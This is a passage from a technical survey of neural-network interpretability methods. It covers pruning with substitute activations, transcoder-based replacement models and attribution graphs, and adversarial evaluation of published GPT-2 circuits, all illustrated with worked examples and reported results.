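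The two rankings can disagree. In the two-unit network, the first unit has a variance of 1/3 and an outgoing weight of 1, so its logit score is 0.333. The second has a variance of 0.104 and a weight of −2, so its score is 0.417. Ranking by variance therefore removes the second unit, while ranking by logit score removes the first. Removing the first is better here even in the worst case, because replacing it with its mean changes the output by at most 1, compared with 1.5 for the second.

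For a single unit in the last hidden layer, the logit score is exactly the average squared change in the logits over the samples. For a single unit in an earlier layer, the score is exactly the average squared change in the next layer's input. It is only a proxy for the change in the output, because later units may switch on or off.

Adding up the scores of several units is also an approximation, because their joint distortion includes a term 2·(wⱼ·wₖ)·Cov(aⱼ, aₖ) for each pair. Two units with identical activations and opposite outgoing weights cancel, so removing both changes nothing, however large their scores. If their outgoing weights are equal, the joint distortion is twice the sum of their scores. Asiaee measured how much such interactions matter for the loss in random blocks of 32 units in a small image classifier. The off-diagonal part of the curvature matrix, which an additive score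 ignores, had 0.849 times the norm of the whole matrix.

Affine substitutes should in principle do better than means. *CORP* (2026) predicts the removed activations from the remaining ones by least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, which has a closed-form solution. Setting all the coefficients to zero gives the means, so the squared error cannot be larger than with means on the samples used for fitting, though it can be on new inputs.

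### From average distortion to agreement

A good causal model should match the original network under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Asiaee tests this with interchange interventions, which set some of the remaining units in both networks to the values they have for another image. The interchange agreement is the share of runs in which the two networks then predict the same class.

A theorem in the paper links this share to D₂, the average squared distance between the two networks' logits. It also uses the margin, which is the original network's highest logit minus its second highest during the swap. Suppose the margin is more than 2ε and no logit differs between the networks by more than ε. Then the smaller network's logit for the original's top class is at most ε lower, and its logits for the other classes are at most ε higher, so the top class stays on top. The networks can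 therefore disagree only if the margin is at most 2ε or some logit differs by more than ε. By Markov's inequality, a squared distance that averages D₂ can exceed ε² in at most a share D₂/ε² of runs. So

agreement ≥ 1 − P(margin ≤ 2ε) − D₂/ε²

If the margin is always at least γ, the middle term is zero for any ε below γ/2. Letting ε approach γ/2 gives

agreement ≥ 1 − 4·D₂/γ²

With D₂ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the networks agree in at least 96 per cent of runs. Once D₂ reaches 0.25, this lower bound is zero and therefore uninformative.

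The constant 4 is larger than necessary. The smallest change that closes a margin of 1 lowers the top logit by 0.5 and raises the runner-up by 0.5, a squared distance of 0.5. If the average squared distance is 0.01, at most 2 per cent of runs can have a change that large, so agreement is at least 98 per cent.

The assumption about the margin is more of a problem. If the domain is connected and the network's answer changes within it, the margin must fall to zero where the answer changes, so we need the longer formula. For example, if 5 per cent of runs have a margin of 1 or less, taking ε = 0.5 gives an agreement of at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 91 per cent.

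D₂ is an average, so it does not limit the worst case. If the logits move by a distance of 10 in one run out of 10,000 and don't move in the others, D₂ is 100/10,000 = 0.01, the same as before, but the maximal influence over those runs is 10. Rankings based on averages have the same weakness. The narrow tent of height 1 and width 0.001 has a variance of only about 0.00017, so it would rank among the safest parts to remove by variance or by logit score.

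The certificate is a lower bound on how often two networks agree. But Asiaee measures D₂ on sampled runs, so this bound is an estimate unless one accounts for sampling error, as Asiaee does in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

### Two descriptions of the same network

For any positive s, ReLU(s·u) = s·ReLU(u), so we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by s and divide its outgoing weights by s without changing the network's output on any input. This multiplies the unit's variance by s² and divides the squared norm of its outgoing weights by s². The logit score stays the same, but we can give the variance any positive value by choosing s.

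In the two-unit network, we can rewrite the second unit as ReLU(2x − 2) with an outgoing weight of −1 without changing the network's function. This raises the unit's variance from 0.104 to 0.417, above the first unit's 0.333, so variance-based pruning now removes the first unit instead of the second. Maximal influence stays the same if the substitute is rescaled along with the unit, which happens automatically when the substitute is zero or the unit's mean.

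Asiaee tested how much this matters in two trained image classifiers, a small convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-56 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. In each network, Asiaee selected half of the units in the last hidden layer to keep, then multiplied each unit in that layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate, and selected half again. The table gives the overlap between the two selections, which is the number of units in both divided by the number in either. The overlap expected by chance is about 1/3, because two random halves share a quarter of the units on average and together cover three quarters.

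| Ranking | Overlap, small network | Overlap, ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit score | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Variance | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| Random choice | 0.333 | 0.356 |

The perfect overlap in the top row follows from the algebra. With half of the small network's units kept, interchange agreement after rescaling was 0.131 higher for the logit score than for variance, so the instability has consequences. But training does not multiply units by random factors of up to 100, so the test does not measure how often the flaw it reveals in the variance ranking does harm. The symmetry is also specific to ReLU and similar units. DeiT uses GELU, a smoother function for which this rescaling changes the output.

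*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre et al., 2024) gives each weight a rescaling-invariant score that can be used to bound the change in output on every input, not only on average. The score multiplies the weights along each path through the network that uses the weight, then adds up the absolute values of these products. Setting a group of weights to zero changes the output by at most the sum of their scores, times the largest absolute input value or 1, whichever is greater.

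In the two-unit network, two paths use the second unit's outgoing weight. One starts at the input and has a product of −2, and the other starts at the unit's bias and has a product of 2, so the score is 4. Since x goes up to 2, zeroing the weight changes the output by at most 8. This bound is certified, but it is four times the true maximum of 2. The theorem covers networks with ReLU units, pooling and skip connections, but not attention. It also requires that no weight or bias changes sign, which always holds for zero ablation but can fail when we fold a mean into a bias.

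### What fine-tuning hides

Pruned networks usually get further training, called fine-tuning, before use. Asiaee pruned hidden units from the last MLP layer of DeiT-Tiny, a smaller version of DeiT-Base. Before pruning, DeiT-Tiny had an accuracy of 84.62 per cent on a set of photographs with 100 classes. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, every method's accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that figure, whether it kept 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the units. The best result, 85.30 per cent, came from keeping a random quarter of the units.

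Random pruning did little damage even before fine-tuning, so it provides only weak evidence that fine-tuning repairs damage. Before fine-tuning, the networks pruned at random, by variance, by weight magnitude or by logit score all had accuracies between 83.2 and 84.6 per cent. The affine substitutes provide much better evidence of recovery, because they reduced accuracy to between 2.6 and 4.4 per cent, close to the 1 per cent of random guessing, and fine-tuning restored it to about 85 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

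Accuracy after fine-tuning measures whether a network of the reduced size can learn the task from that starting point. It does not measure influence, because the definition of influence keeps the rest of the network fixed. Here, even a network that had lost nearly all its accuracy before fine-tuning could learn the task.

The choice of units matters more when more of them are removed. Berisha and colleagues removed half of the hidden units across DeiT-Tiny's MLP layers, starting from an accuracy of 72.02 per cent on the full thousand classes. Ranking units by variance and folding in the means of the removed units gave an accuracy of 39.58 per cent before fine-tuning and 70.61 per cent after. Ranking by weight magnitude gave 3.56 per cent before and 68.49 per cent after. Ten epochs of fine-tuning therefore closed most of the gap between the two methods.

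Results for language models are mixed. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports that when the remaining weights are adjusted to reconstruct the lost output, the differences between pruning criteria disappear as models get larger. In models specialized for one task, *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that choosing neurons by their activations preserved more performance than random pruning at every pruning level tested.

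### Interchange tests

The interchange tests involve no fine-tuning, so they say more about the original network. Asiaee ran 2,000 swaps per test on the two convolutional classifiers, giving each remaining unit a 50 per cent chance of taking its value from another image. These were the agreement rates for the small network:

| Method | 75% of units kept | 50% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means, ranked by logit score | 0.858 | 0.675 | 0.483 |
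| Means, ranked by variance | 0.850 | 0.666 | 0.456 |
| Curvature-weighted constants | 0.720 | 0.582 | 0.455 |
| Random choice of units | 0.723 | 0.538 | 0.378 |
| Affine substitutes | 0.388 | 0.282 | 0.217 |

Both rankings clearly beat a random choice, but the difference between them is too small to be reliable at 75 and 50 per cent. The pattern is the same for ResNet-56, but agreement is lower, at 0.628, 0.369 and 0.159 for the logit score and 0.620, 0.361 and 0.152 for variance. The flaw in the variance ranking therefore made little difference in networks that were not modified after training.

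The curvature-weighted constants, which are the c* from the replacement risk, did even worse than the means until Asiaee refitted all the constants together, because each c* is optimal only if the other units keep their normal values. Pruning in two rounds and recomputing the scores in between also raised agreement, from 0.584 to 0.614 with half of the units kept.

Agreement under swaps can be far lower than accuracy. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in the last hidden layer left an accuracy of 98.0 per cent but an agreement of only 78.2 per cent. Swapping the activations of the kept units in that layer adds the same amount to the logits of both networks, so with constant substitutes the swap does not change the distance between them. But mixing activations from two images often leaves the top classes close together, and then a small difference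 in the logits is enough to change the answer.

The agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many units each run swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* reports that, in a similar digit network, agreement for variance-based pruning with half the units kept fell from 0.990 to 0.689 when the chance of swapping each unit rose from 10 to 50 per cent. The maximal change in the logits would have been the same in both cases, because it does not depend on the swaps.

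Affine substitutes, unlike constants, depend on the units that the test swaps. During a swap, the units marked for removal keep their values from the first image in the original network, but their affine substitutes are computed partly from the second image. The substitutes can therefore be wrong under a swap even if they predict the removed units perfectly on ordinary inputs. This probably explains much of the low agreement in the table, since the small network with affine substitutes still classified about 87 per cent of ordinary test images correctly with half of the units kept. Asiaee suggests instead that the extra parameters may overfit the samples or optimize a measure that does not carry over to the swaps.

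The result also depends on how one measures the change. When Asiaee kept only 64 of the 512 units in the digit network, affine substitutes with 16 inputs each preserved the original network's predicted class slightly more often than constants did (agreement was 0.05 higher), but they moved the predicted probabilities much further from the original's (KL divergence was 1.18 higher).

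## Replacing the MLP layers of a language model with transcoders

Constants and affine functions are too simple to replace every MLP layer in a language model, so researchers use transcoders. A transcoder is a wide layer trained to produce an MLP layer's output from the same input while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. These units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames, more often than MLP neurons do, since those often respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder usually has far more units than the layer it replaces, so it is simpler only in that there are fewer active units to follow on any one input.

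### One layer at a time

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the transcoder for an MLP layer with input x as

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  TC(x) = W₂z + b₂

Each feature has a row of W₁, which determines how active it is, and a column of W₂, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activity. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

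The first term is the squared error. The second is λ times the sum of the activities, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, a wide enough transcoder could copy the MLP layer almost perfectly and be just as hard to understand.

Transcoders also make it easy to calculate how features affect each other. If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct contribution to the input of j at the same position is zᵢ·(dᵢ·eⱼ), where dᵢ is the column of W₂ for i and eⱼ is the row of W₁ for j. The factor dᵢ·eⱼ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text.

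Dunefsky and colleagues replaced single MLP layers in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with transcoders and measured how much the average prediction loss rose over 3.2 million tokens of web text. The transcoders did at least as well as the older method of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's output from that same output, so it cannot explain how the layer computes that output. The rise in average loss can understate how much a replacement changes the model's predictions, because decreases in loss on some tokens offset increases on others.

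They also replaced one MLP layer of GPT-2 small with a transcoder on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which the model has to continue with a number above 37. The network kept most of its performance when they set all but a handful of the transcoder's features to zero, but it needed many more of the original neurons to do as well. Even with the whole transcoder, the network performed worse than with the original layer, and including the 24th feature in their ranking made performance drop sharply.

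### All layers at once

The largest experiments come from the AI company Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the input at layer l, the features' activities aₗ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷₗ are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ),  ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

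JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The matrices E and D play the roles of W₁ and W₂, and are trained jointly for all layers. Cross-layer transcoders are designed this way because consecutive layers often strengthen the same feature, and a cross-layer transcoder needs only one copy of it, instead of the copy per layer that separate transcoders need.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had an average of 88 features active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features and an error of about 21.7 per cent.

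The full replacement model replaces every MLP output with the reconstruction ŷₗ and keeps the original attention layers. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. If we define the distance between two outputs as 0 when their top tokens match and 1 when they differ, the average change is 0.5 and the maximal influence is 1, because at least one prompt produced a mismatch. With a finer distance such as KL divergence, the maximum would still be unknown, and we would have to search for the prompt with the largest change, as other researchers have tried to do for circuits.

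The mismatches arise partly because errors build up. The transcoder was trained on the original network's activations, but in the full replacement model its later features receive activations that earlier errors have changed. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts from its own tasks, though its model and transcoders also differ from those of Ameisen and colleagues. In image classifiers, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found little loss from replacing late layers but clear damage from replacing all layers at every position.

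### An exact match on one prompt

To study a particular prompt p, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original network on p and record its attention patterns (how much each head draws from each earlier position) and the denominators its normalization steps divide by. They also record the transcoder's error at each layer and position,

eₗ(p) = yₗ(p) − ŷₗ(p)

where yₗ is the original MLP output. They then run the replacement on p with the attention patterns and denominators frozen, adding each eₗ(p) as a constant. At the first layer, the transcoder receives the same input as in the recording, so its output plus the error term equals the original MLP output. The second layer therefore also receives its original input, and so on up to the final output, which matches the original exactly.

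The match would be exact for any substitute. If the transcoder always output zero, for example, the error terms would be the full MLP outputs. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoder is accurate.

Correcting the error at one input can increase the maximal change in output. Suppose we replace the second unit of the two-unit network with the affine function x/2 − 0.25, and treat x = 2 as the prompt. The unit's output there is 1 and the substitute's is 0.75, so the error term is 0.25. Adding it turns the substitute into x/2 and the network into y = x − 2·(x/2) = 0. This matches the original output at x = 2, but at x = 1 the original output is 1, so the maximal change over inputs from 0 to 2 rises from 0.5 to 1.

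If the domain contains only the prompt p, the maximal influence of the local substitute is zero. Another prompt needs a different substitute, because its error terms and attention patterns are different. Finding zero influence for each prompt with its own substitute therefore does not bound the maximal influence of any single substitute over all the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

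### How much influence the error terms carry

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model computes its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ·w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the total weight of the direct paths between them. With attention and normalization frozen, these paths are linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error terms have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains them.

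To measure influence along longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that each node's incoming shares add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, A² gives the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three, and the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This gives two scores. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that leads back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score gives partial credit. It averages the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come directly from error terms, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

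Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one feature and 20 per cent from an error term, and the feature gets 75 per cent from a token and 25 per cent from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78. The completeness score is higher because it counts the feature as an explanation of the output even though an error term partly drives the feature.

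These values are close to published ones. The first two rows of the table are for a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The other rows come from two later projects. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of active features per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders.

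| Transcoder | Network | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each layer | 18-layer model | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Cross-layer | 18-layer model | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Cross-layer, fixed number active | Qwen3-8B | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Cross-layer, from the library | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

The networks and prompts differ between rows, so only the methods in the first two rows can be ranked against each other. In the "telephone" graph, error terms account for 39 per cent of the influence on the answer even with the cross-layer transcoder. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder also leaves 27 per cent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

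Error terms can matter a lot even if their share is small. If a feature receives +10 and −10 from two other features and +1 from an error term, the error term's share is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. But the two large inputs cancel, so removing the error term would reduce the feature's total input from 1 to 0 and switch the feature off.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

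The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. These two groups together activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct edges to "Austin". The researchers grouped and labelled the features by hand before testing them.

They then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals. Finally, they found the California features in a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

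The swap is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state on this prompt, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. It resembles an interchange intervention, but the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. They also suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal activity, which is never negative. The changes in output are therefore lower bounds on the effect that such extreme values can have, but not on the effect of the features' normal values.

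Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often changes the output too little. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, and that the rest of the mechanism keeps working when the features are set to zero.

### Testing the predicted influences

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated each active feature in the original model separately and measured the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it. A feature's influence score predicted this divergence better than its activity or its direct edge to the output. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted influence and the measured effect of one feature on the other was 0.72.

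Part of this agreement follows from the design of the test. To ablate a feature, they changed its contribution to the MLP outputs of a few layers, held those outputs at the changed values and kept the attention patterns frozen. This almost guarantees a direct effect of one feature on another, as they point out, so only the effects that pass through other features really test the graph.

A stricter test compared the effects of the same change in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the original activations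 more accurately. So low reconstruction error does not ensure that the replacement model responds to changes as the original does.

### The same output by different steps

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a different computation from the one it imitates. The original layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately. When the training data repeated one point often enough, the transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the layer processes it like any other. This reduced activity because one active feature could replace three. Penalizing differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the layer's removed the feature. Olah presents this as a preliminary result in a very small network.

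Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a small Boolean network known to compute its results in several steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour with features that computed each result from the input in a single step. If such a transcoder matches the original on every input in the domain, the maximal influence of the replacement is zero, but its graph still misrepresents how the network computes the answer.

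The sparsity penalty encourages these shortcuts. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature grows with the length of all its output vectors joined into one. If a feature contributes equally to four layers, its joined vector is only twice as long as that of a feature that contributes to one, so it is penalized less than four separate features would be. Zhuo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their transcoder averaged 10 active features per layer, but it had 13.8 in the third layer and only 0.9 in the last, where features from earlier layers produced much of the output.

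Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not show this. They accept the risk because cross-layer graphs are much easier to read.

### What the method is for

Ameisen and colleagues also note that, because attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to features marking option B as correct, but doesn't show why the model picked 1945. Error terms can hide even more. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not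 trace why the model refused.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and say their published cases are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does. They argue that the method is useful because it suggests hypotheses people would not have thought to test. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ends with that word, and changing them changed the ending. An experienced user can often spot the main mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours. The method has also spread beyond Anthropic. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is an open library for making such graphs, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

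Using transcoders to form hypotheses does not require a bound on the maximal influence. If an intervention on the original model confirms a hypothesis, it doesn't matter that the substitute would fail on other prompts. A claim that the model has no dangerous mechanism does require one, because it covers prompts nobody has examined and any computation hidden in the error terms. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their current method found no problems in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

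## Searching for the inputs on which three language-model circuits fail

The most direct way to find a prompt on which a replacement fails is to try many prompts and sort them by how much the output changes. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They replaced everything outside each circuit, so a large change in output shows that the circuit does not account for the network's behaviour on that prompt.

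### The three circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Some of its 26 attention heads detect the name that occurs twice, others steer later heads away from that name, and the rest copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues had already tried a worst-case search, but over heads instead of prompts. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full network, then compared the average logit differences of the two. The gap between these averages was small for random sets and for sets of a single head type. A greedy search for sets that widened it found a gap of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full network's normal logit difference.

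*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes the greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which finishes a date range with a later year, as in the war prompts used to test transcoders. A few attention heads pass on the start year, and four late MLP layers raise the probability of later years. Hanna and colleagues measured the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones. This difference was 81.7 per cent for the full network and 72.7 per cent for the circuit when the rest of the network received prompts with a start year ending in 01.

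Heimersheim and Janiak found the docstring circuit in 2023, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. The prompt is a Python function followed by the start of its documentation, which describes the arguments in order, and the model has to name the next argument.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists the connections in all three circuits, with 1,041 for indirect objects, 262 for greater-than and 37 for docstrings. The docstring list contains the connections that Heimersheim and Janiak thought most important but had no software to test. Even on average, the docstring circuit gives the right argument a logit 1.6 below that of the best wrong one, whereas in the full model it is 0.48 above.

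### A million pairs of prompts

Each component of a transformer reads the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so it is possible to change what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. Suppose the connection from X to Y is outside the circuit. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso first run the whole network on a corrupted prompt x̃ and store X's output. Then they run it on the clean prompt x, subtract X's contribution from Y's input and add the stored one. This is resample ablation applied to single connections. If M(x) is the full network's prediction and C(x, x̃) the prediction after they have done this for every connection outside the circuit, they measure

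KL( M(x) ‖ C(x, x̃) )

The largest value over all pairs is the variant of maximal influence in which the patched-in value varies as well as the input.

For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and tested all million pairs. The divergence had a mean of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64 for indirect objects, 3.91 and 12.07 for docstrings, and 2.09 and 5.31 for greater-than. If a network were certain of its answer, a divergence of 14.64 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million. Each maximum is a lower bound on the maximal influence over all pairs the templates allow.

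### What the worst pairs have in common

In the worst indirect-object pair, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany, and the corrupted prompt is about three men and a drink. The full network predicts "Tiffany" and the circuit predicts "them". Many of the worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts but become active when romantic objects appear. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly at the highest percentiles for kisses and necklaces, though it also did poorly for some other objects. They did not test their explanation by looking for those parts of the network.

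The ten worst pairs are weak evidence that romance matters. They contain only six different clean prompts. One, about a kiss, appears four times, and three of the six involve a basketball. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name, the giver has a man's name, and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names. This pattern might matter more than romance, but nobody has tested either explanation.

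Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function whose arguments include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", which isn't an argument in the clean prompt. The two researchers infer that components outside the circuit play a strong role and perhaps become active only on certain inputs. They looked for a more specific explanation but could not confirm one statistically.

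For greater-than, the worst pairs combine a late start year such as 1694 with a corrupted one such as 1601. The paper's explanation is that few end years are valid after 94 and nearly all are valid after 01. But if the full network divided its probability equally among 95 to 99, and the circuit divided it equally among 02 to 99, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0, which is little more than half of the observed 5.31. The circuit's top answer also matches the full network's in all ten pairs, which doesn't fit the explanation well.

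Some of these divergences are hard to reconcile with the answers listed beside them. In one indirect-object pair, "Erica" is the top answer of both the full network and the circuit, but the divergence is 13.35, which should mean that the circuit gave the network's likely answers almost no probability. In a greater-than pair with a start year of 1788, the network's and the circuit's logits for "89" and "90" differ by at most 0.02, but the divergence is 5.13. The calculation or the lists may contain an error. The researchers' second experiment does not show this problem, so it deserves more weight.

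### The objection that the test is too harsh

Mixing all the pairs demands more of the circuits than their discoverers claimed, and that second experiment responds to this objection. In the original tests, a corrupted prompt had much more in common with its clean partner. Indirect-object partners had the same place and object, greater-than partners had the same noun and century, and docstring partners differed only in some of the argument names. Wang and colleagues scored only the difference between two names' logits, and they averaged activations separately for each template to keep the grammar constant. Their circuit need not reproduce how often GPT-2 continues with "her" or "the" instead of a name, which may well depend on whether the prompt has someone giving a kiss or a drink.

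uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that Wang and colleagues' explanation makes no use of the place or the object, that the task can be done without this information, and that the mixed prompts still follow the same templates. This is a good argument against treating the explanation as complete. It is weaker against the circuit as a set of heads that picks between two names, because KL divergence also counts changes to every other word.

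They also drew a million pairs matched in the original way:

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

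The objection holds for the averages, which fall by a factor of 3 to 26. But the indirect-object and docstring circuits still fail badly on some pairs, and the maximum for the indirect-object circuit is now 15 times the mean.

These failures also count against the indirect-object circuit at the task it is meant to explain, choosing between the two names. When Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen, the full network predicts "Stephen" and the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". The circuit's top answer is the giver in all ten of the worst original pairs. The object is a kiss, a necklace or a ring in eight of the ten, although these are only three of the eight objects in the data. This supports the romantic explanation better than the mixed pairs do. However, all ten prompts contain the phrase "had a lot of fun at", so the wording may matter as much as the object.

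*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that, for the same task, the average effect of restoring single heads was essentially unchanged with new places and objects, such as airports and pens. This doesn't contradict the failures above, because the result is an average and the new objects were neutral.

The greater-than circuit performs well even on its worst original pair, in which the start year is 1520. The full network's top predictions for the end year are 30, 25 and 40, and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All of these are valid. The circuit doesn't reproduce the network's tendency to predict round numbers, but it was never claimed to.

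Some researchers doubt that single inputs can reveal much about a mechanism. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit may match the full model on one input by coincidence and compute something different on other inputs, which is a good reason not to trust agreement on a single prompt. But one clear disagreement is enough to show that the circuit and the model compute different functions, though not that they differ often.

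Average faithfulness can also mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and found that the one with better average faithfulness sometimes performed worse on new prompts, even when ablation used resampled values. In such cases, with zero ablation on the greater-than task, it performed about 25 percentage points worse than the other circuit.

### What a sample can guarantee

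Whatever the distribution, a random sample can bound a high percentile of the divergence, though not its maximum. To bound the 95th percentile from above, we draw n independent pairs and take the 96th percentile of their divergences, which leaves a safety margin ε of 0.01. With n = 1,282, this is the 52nd largest value. It is below the true 95th percentile only if 51 or fewer of the draws come from the top 5 per cent of the distribution. We would expect about 64, and the chance of 51 or fewer is just under 5 per cent, so the bound holds with 95 per cent confidence.

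In general, if xₚ is the true value at the fraction p and x̂ is the value in position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ of the sorted sample, then

P(x̂ ≥ xₚ) = P( Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1 )

because x̂ is too low exactly when at least ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ draws fall below xₚ. A wider margin needs fewer draws. With ε = 0.04, we need only 59 and take the largest of them, since the chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. But the resulting bound may be far above the true percentile. Higher percentiles with narrow margins are more expensive. For the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9 per cent confidence, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 31,236 draws are necessary.

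The draws must be independent, but the million mixed pairs are not. Each prompt belongs to 1,000 of them, which is how one corrupted docstring prompt could appear in seven of the ten worst pairs. The two researchers therefore count the mixed pairs as only 1,000 draws, which gives 92 per cent confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. They drew the original pairs independently, so the table's sample percentiles for those pairs are very close to the true ones.

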